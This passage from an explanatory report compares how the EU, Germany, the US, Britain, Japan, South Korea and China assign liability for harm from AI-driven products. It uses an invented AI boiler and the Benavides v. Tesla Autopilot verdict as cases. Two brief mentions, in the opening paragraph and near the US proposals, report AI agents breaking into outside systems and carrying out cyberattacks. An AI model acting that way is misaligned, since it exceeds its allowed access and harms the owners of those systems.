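The dispute returned in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems during testing. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted the rules back, and one of them, Kim van Sparrentak, called for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended its decision. The disagreement does not strictly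 follow party lines. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the policy researcher Risto Uuk names Axel Voss, also a centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law.

Kokalari's reply does not distinguish preventing harm from paying for it. The association can be fined under the AI Act, but the tenant does not receive the money. For physical products, though, the loss of the second directive matters less than its supporters suggest. The tenant can most easily claim against the maker under the Product Liability Directive, which already offers disclosure and presumptions and does not require proof of carelessness. A boiler in a field trial is probably covered too, because the directive includes the first use of a product in the course of business, even free of charge. Claimants lose most from the withdrawal when the wrongdoer only uses the AI, or when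 the harm is a refused loan rather than an injury.

Simplification was also a doubtful reason for withdrawing the directive. Companies that operate AI across the EU still face 27 national versions of fault liability, which the directive would have made partly uniform.

### Strict liability for whoever runs the device

Some countries already hold the person who runs a dangerous machine liable for harm even without fault. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually its owner, must compensate anyone the vehicle injures while in operation, even if it was driven carefully. The main exception is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. Compulsory insurance covers the keeper, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer.

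This works well for automated cars. A pedestrian hit by a car that misread a lane marking does not have to find a software defect. The insurer pays, takes over the pedestrian's rights, and can then sue the carmaker under product liability law with its own experts. In 2017 Germany doubled its cap on keepers' liability, to 10 million euros for injuries, when the car was driving itself at a high level of automation. The government has since proposed extending keeper liability to e-scooters, and the Bundestag was due to vote on the bill on 9 July (Hausding, 2026, *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*).

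In October 2020 the European Parliament called for something similar for AI, with strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, compulsory insurance, and compensation of up to 2 million euros for death or injury. Operators would have included both the party using the system and a company that kept control of it remotely, so the association and the boiler maker could both have been liable. In 2022 the Commission chose the milder presumption instead and planned to review the need for strict liability later.

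The main argument for operator liability is that an injured person should not have to explain a machine that the operator chose to run for its own benefit. Liability would also make operators weigh accidents against savings. Suppose one boiler in 100,000 causes an injury like the tenant's each year. The expected cost is 9 euros per boiler per year, or 3,600 euros for the association's 400 boilers. If the new setting saved each household 5 euros of gas, an operator that had to pay for the injuries would see that the setting cost more than it saved.

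Industry groups have mostly objected to product liability, but their objections also apply to operator liability. According to an entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026), the industry federation BDI argues that the reform shifts a balanced system against industry, adds uncertainty and invites abusive claims. For operators, the uncertainty is the most serious problem. If an insurer had no data on AI boilers and feared ten times as many accidents, its premium could start at 36,000 euros a year, and a small landlord might keep old boilers that are more dangerous. Compulsory accident reporting would help insurers set a fairer price, and a cap would limit the worst case.

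A landlord also has little influence over a neural network that somebody else trains and updates. Making the landlord pay first could turn it into another moral crumple zone, where the nearest party is held liable for the maker's mistake. Recourse against the maker reduces this problem only if the maker still exists and the landlord can afford to sue.

There is a good case for strict operator liability for cars and delivery robots, because they endanger strangers in public, and German experience with vehicle keepers suggests that insurance can cover the cost. For the boiler, the product liability claim is already enough in most cases. It fails in a few predictable situations: when the maker is bankrupt and no other liable company can pay, when the boiler falls under the 1985 rules, or when more than ten years have passed. A boiler that lasts 15 years is past that limit for its last five years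 unless a substantial modification has restarted the period. Making professional operators strictly liable in only those situations, with compulsory insurance, would protect tenants at a much lower cost than a general rule.

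## Who pays for harm under US, British and Asian law

Congress has never passed a general law on compensation for defective products, so a tenant in Florida poisoned by the invented boiler would sue under state law, usually before a jury, with a lawyer who takes a share of any winnings. In Britain, Japan, South Korea and China, victims of a faulty boiler must also sue. For self-driving cars, however, these countries mostly make an insurer or the vehicle's operator pay first and argue about blame afterwards.

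### What a claimant has to prove in the United States

An injured person can bring several claims at once. Negligence requires proof that the company was careless, for example by releasing an update without repeating its blocked-intake tests. A design defect claim concerns the product itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, sets out the two tests Florida courts use for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

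The boiler would probably fail the risk-utility test, because its earlier software was a safer design and, on the invented figures above, the expected cost of injuries exceeded the value of the gas saved.

The tenant could also claim that the maker failed to warn about a danger that was not obvious. Few tenants would guess that an overnight update had reduced their safety margin. But the tenant would have to show that a warning would have changed what happened, for example by prompting them to buy a separate carbon monoxide alarm.

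Florida law judges a product's design by the state of the art at the time the maker built it. This rule works better for a ladder than for a boiler that the maker updates every month. The tenant would have to argue that the update was a new design, or rely on negligence. The EU's new directive, by contrast, covers a product's safety for as long as the maker can update it.

### Whether software is a product

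The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines products as tangible goods, plus other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Courts rarely have to decide whether the software inside a boiler is itself a product, because it comes with a tangible one. The question matters for the cloud model and for a claim against the supplier that trained the network.

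US courts have disagreed on whether software is a product under product liability law. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey used to score defendants before trial was not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, as far as they concerned the design of its app and not the ideas in its conversations. The parties later settled. The Florida approach fits physical devices better, because they cause harm through what they do rather than through ideas they express.

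### When federal approval blocks a claim

Federal law sometimes overrides state claims, a doctrine called preemption. Preemption is strongest for medical devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Federal law bars states from adding safety requirements for devices, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a jury verdict against an approved design would count as such a requirement. The injured person can still argue that the maker broke the FDA's rules, but this is hard to prove because much of the approval file is confidential.

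In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that state-law claims generally survive for devices that need only show substantial equivalence. Makers of two insulin pumps that do the same job can therefore face very different claims. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which adjusted background insulin automatically, received premarket approval in 2016. The two pumps whose recalls appear above went through lighter reviews, so their users probably keep most of their claims.

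The rule makes some sense because FDA staff have already weighed an approved pump's benefits against its risks, while a jury sees only the person the pump hurt. But the FDA does not compensate anyone, so a patient injured by a flaw the reviewers missed may receive nothing.

Carmakers have much less protection from state claims. The federal vehicle safety statute expressly preserves these claims even if a car meets every federal standard. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over missing airbags because it would have defeated a deliberate federal choice, but in 2011 the Court refused to block a seat belt claim. No federal standard limits where drivers may use a system like Tesla's Autopilot or specifies how the system must check their attention. Federal consumer product law also preserves state claims over boilers.

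### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home from his office in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it, and its instructions warned against using it on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee was on the phone booking a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it. He was also pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. The car ran a stop sign in Key Largo and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing next to the Tahoe, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

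Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. The family also sued McGee, who settled for an undisclosed sum. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, Fortune (2025) reported. She let the design claims go to trial, along with a claim for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. She wrote that a jury could find that Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life".

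The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately and that Autopilot had three design defects, which Tesla (2025) listed in its post-trial motion:

- It worked on roads it was not designed for, because Tesla had not restricted it by location (geofencing).
- It checked attention through the driver's hands on the wheel, not with a camera.
- Its emergency braking covered only obstacles in the car's own lane.

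The monitoring claim had the most striking evidence. Autopilot shut itself off if a driver ignored its warnings, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had triggered 23 of these shut-offs in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. It said that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped and that the experts had not named one with all three missing features. The point about features is narrow, because General Motors had sold a Cadillac since 2017 that allowed hands-free driving only on mapped motorways and watched the driver with a camera, and a longer lockout required no new technology.

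Tesla's argument about causation is stronger. McGee had his foot on the accelerator and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. The plaintiffs therefore had to persuade the jury that he would have behaved differently in a car that supervised him better. Driving experiments make that plausible, since people are less attentive when automation is reliable, but they cannot show what McGee would have done.

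### From $129 million to $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). The jury set compensation at $59 million for the parents and $70 million for Angulo, $129 million in all. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million, or $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

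McGee's share was $86.43 million, of which the victims can collect only what he and any insurer can pay. At the time, Florida did not generally require drivers to insure against injuring other people. In the EU, a maker held liable for a defect would owe the whole $129 million, whatever the driver had done, but would not owe punitive damages.

To award punitive damages, the jury needed "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The law firm Hanson Bridgett doubts that the award was excessive for a company worth about $1 trillion. The award is 0.02% of that value, although the firm gives a figure a hundred times too small.

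Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to reverse the judgment or at least apply Florida's cap, which generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages.

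The result depends on what the court multiplies by three. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, so the award would fit under the cap. Three times Tesla's own share is much less:

| If the appeal court... | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| upholds the verdict | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
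| caps them at Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| removes them | $42.57m | 0 | $42.57m |
| removes them and cuts total compensation to $69m, as Tesla's motion asked | $22.77m | 0 | $22.77m |
| finds Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). Refusing will have saved it money only if the court removes the punitive damages or cuts them below about $17 million. Its best argument against them may rest on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Federal courts must follow Florida law on this point, so the question is whether the evidence in the two cases matches.

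### Later lawsuits and proposed laws

Tesla has since settled other cases, including a suit over a pedestrian who died in Arizona in 2023 in a crash involving its Full Self-Driving system (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). It also settled a suit over a fatal 2023 collision with a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

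In a newer case resembling Benavides, the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver in June 2026 after a Model 3 crashed into her home in Katy, Texas (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Tesla will probably repeat its argument that the driver was the only cause.

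A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. It lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A separate bipartisan proposal in the Senate would make the makers and users of advanced AI models liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. That proposal is a response to cyberattacks by AI agents and would do little for someone injured by a boiler or a car.

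### Britain: the insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the motor insurer is liable first if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, as HF's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) explains. The injured person does not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. Taylor Wessing calls this a "single insurer" model, because one policy covers both the victim and the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can recover what it paid from whoever was responsible. Insurance Post expects claims against manufacturers to rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products.

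An insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame, and nothing to a person whose decision to let the car drive itself at the wrong time was the only cause of the accident. If the owner tampered with the software or skipped an update they should have known was critical to safety, the insurer can refuse to pay the owner. It still has to pay a pedestrian, and may then try to recover the money from the owner.

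The scheme covers only vehicles that the government recognises as able to drive themselves, so it excludes cars like McGee's. After a crash, the insurer has to find out whether the person or the car was in control, so the law firm Browne Jacobson wants insurers to get collision data immediately and on a neutral basis. APIL, an association of lawyers who act for injured people, would avoid the question by extending the insurer's strict liability to every vehicle with automated features, whether or not those features were on. Its members have an interest in easier claims, but the argument is sound because a pedestrian's injuries are the same either way.

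Criminal responsibility has separate rules. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in the vehicle and able to take control while an approved feature drives it. That person is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, with some exceptions, but must still respond when the car signals them to take over. The immunity would not have protected the safety driver in Tempe, whose job was to supervise a test car.

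An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer, is responsible for the driving instead of the user. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau describes the entity as primarily responsible for the offences, though the regulator would mostly deal with it through fines and orders. The entity must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. If nobody in the vehicle can take control, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems.

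The government is bringing the 2024 Act into force in stages. Its rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026). The remaining secondary legislation is expected during 2026 and 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing*. The insurance scheme does not depend on this timetable, because the 2018 Act is already in force.

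### British law on other products

The insurer-first scheme does not cover boilers, so a poisoned tenant in Liverpool would have to sue the maker under the 1987 Act or for negligence. The 1987 Act implements the EU's old 1985 rules, so a strict liability claim over a faulty update three years after sale would be as weak as under those rules.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on product liability on 8 October 2026. Its *Product liability* page lists provisional proposals to treat software and AI systems as products however the maker delivers them, restart the ten-year limit on claims after a substantial modification, and add a rebuttable presumption of defect where a claimant faces "exceptional evidential difficulties". This presumption sounds narrower than the EU's equivalent. The list contains no new power to order disclosure, but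 English courts already make each side hand over relevant documents.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the Commission plans its final report for late 2027, so a new law is unlikely before 2028. Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU's new directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. A tenant in Belfast could then find it much easier to claim over a boiler than a tenant in Liverpool with the same model.

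In the meantime, judges may have to fill the gap. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers, has drafted a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI and consulted on it until February 2026 (SCL, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*). The statement will not bind courts, but they may well find it persuasive.

### Who pays first in Japan, South Korea and China

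| | Crash of a self-driving car | Poisoning by a boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | The car's operator, through compulsory insurance | The maker, or possibly the building's owner |
| South Korea | The car's operator, through compulsory insurance | The maker |
| China | The compulsory insurer up to a cap, then any optional insurer, then whoever is liable | The maker or the seller, as the victim chooses |

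Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act makes the person who operates a car for their own benefit liable for injuries unless they prove that they and the driver were careful, that the victim or someone else was at fault, and that the car had no defect. An operator whose car has a hidden software fault cannot prove that it had no defect, so they have to pay. In 2018, a government panel decided to keep this rule for automated cars and let insurers recover from manufacturers. Compulsory insurance pays at most 30 million yen for a death.

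South Korea has a similar rule. In 2020 it gave insurers an express right to recover from whoever is responsible for a defect in an automated car. It also set up a committee to investigate accidents involving these cars and required the cars to record data. The investigations and data help insurers as much as victims, because the right to recover is of little use without evidence.

China's compulsory car insurance pays at most 200,000 yuan per accident, and the costs of a serious injury quickly exceed that. Shenzhen adopted rules for automated cars in 2022. When the car is responsible for a crash, the driver pays compensation, or the owner or manager does if the car has no driver. Whoever pays can then claim from the maker if a defect caused the crash.

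None of these schemes covers a boiler. In Japan, the poisoned sister could sue the maker under the Product Liability Act, but the Act covers only movable goods, so it excludes a cloud model sold separately. If a court treated the fixed boiler as part of the building, the owner could be strictly liable for it under the Civil Code. Korean law lets courts presume a defect if the harm happened in normal use, came from something under the maker's control and would not ordinarily happen without a defect. It also allows up to triple damages if the maker knew of the defect and did nothing. South Korea's AI Basic Act does not provide compensation for victims.

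### Jury trials against insurer-first schemes

Insurer-first schemes should compensate victims faster than lawsuits over defects. Benavides Leon died in April 2019, the jury reached its verdict more than six years later, and the award could still be overturned on appeal. A British insurer would pay a pedestrian without first arguing over whether the car was defective, although it could still dispute the amount. There have been too few claims involving self-driving cars to measure how long they take.

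The victim also keeps more of the money than in the United States, where lawyers usually charge nothing unless they win but then often take a third or more. That arrangement lets people without savings sue Tesla, but lawyers have little reason to accept a case with modest injuries, because proving a software defect can cost more than the claim is worth.

However, an insurer-first scheme determines who pays but doesn't set the amount. England and Wales have a small, fixed award for bereavement, and parents can get it only if their child was under 18. The Florida jury gave Benavides Leon's parents $59 million, but they would not have qualified for the bereavement award in England and Wales.

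Trials usually make more evidence public than settlements, which tend to end the process before outsiders learn much. The Benavides jury heard about the 23 shut-offs and about statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on what the cars could do. An independent researcher also recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for it, according to Electrek. In a motion filed before the sanction, Tesla complained that the dispute over the data had prejudiced the jury. An insurer would normally settle a claim against a carmaker privately, or never bring one.

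The Chamber of Commerce argues that verdicts like this one discourage innovation, because a company that adds one safety feature risks liability for not adding others. That concern is reasonable for emergency braking, which only adds protection. It applies less to Autopilot, because a system that takes over the steering also makes drivers more likely to stop watching the road.

Insurers put a different kind of pressure on makers. Suppose an insurer pays £40,000 for an injury and would need £60,000 of expert evidence to prove a defect. It would not sue over that one claim. If it had 50 such claims involving the same model, it would see a pattern that no single victim could. It could then spend the £60,000 to recover £2 million, and could charge owners of that model more. But the insurer recovers only what it has paid, so a maker might still find it cheaper to keep paying than to fix the car.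 Punitive damages exist partly to deter makers from doing that.

The two approaches can be combined. An insurer could pay the victim promptly, and the law could require the insurer to report every suspected defect to the regulator, with the crash data, whether or not it sues. That would preserve much of the public benefit of a trial without making the victim wait for one.

### How contracts and insurance move the loss

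Companies can agree among themselves who finally bears a loss. Suppose a British court orders the boiler maker to pay a tenant £800,000 for a loss caused entirely by the neural network supplier's error. If the supply contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, say £50,000, the maker bears the other £750,000.

Contracts can also shift the cost towards the landlord. The maker's terms might require the housing association to reimburse it for any claim that follows an unanswered alert. If the association missed a warning about a weak air supply among hundreds of messages, it could have to pay for the harm caused by a dangerous update. Under British law, a company cannot use a contract to exclude liability to the tenant for injury caused by negligence, but businesses are much freer to shift the cost to each other.

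The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to spot or prevent the harm. Liability caps have a purpose, since a small supplier that earns £50,000 from a contract cannot cover unlimited injury claims. A better contract would require the supplier to hold, for example, £5 million of insurance and would cap liability at that amount.

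That only works if the insurance covers AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injuries arising from generative AI. A network that chooses an air ratio is not generative, so the boiler should remain covered under that wording. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to any use of AI, for policies covering directors and professional services. If insurers copied it into ordinary liability policies, the boiler maker could lose cover for its boilers.

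Many liability policies also exclude cyberattacks. If an intruder lowered the boilers' air ratio, the insurer might refuse to pay for the resulting poisonings. The British government will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to Martin's *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (2026).

In Florida, a company usually pays punitive damages from its own funds because the state does not let it insure against punishment for its own misconduct.

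An AI exclusion in the maker's insurance hurts the tenant most if the maker is insolvent. A 2010 British law lets an injured person claim directly from an insolvent company's insurer, but only on the terms of the policy, so the exclusion would defeat the claim. Motor insurance is compulsory, and the law stops insurers from relying on most exclusions against a pedestrian, but no British law requires a boiler maker to insure against liability for its products.
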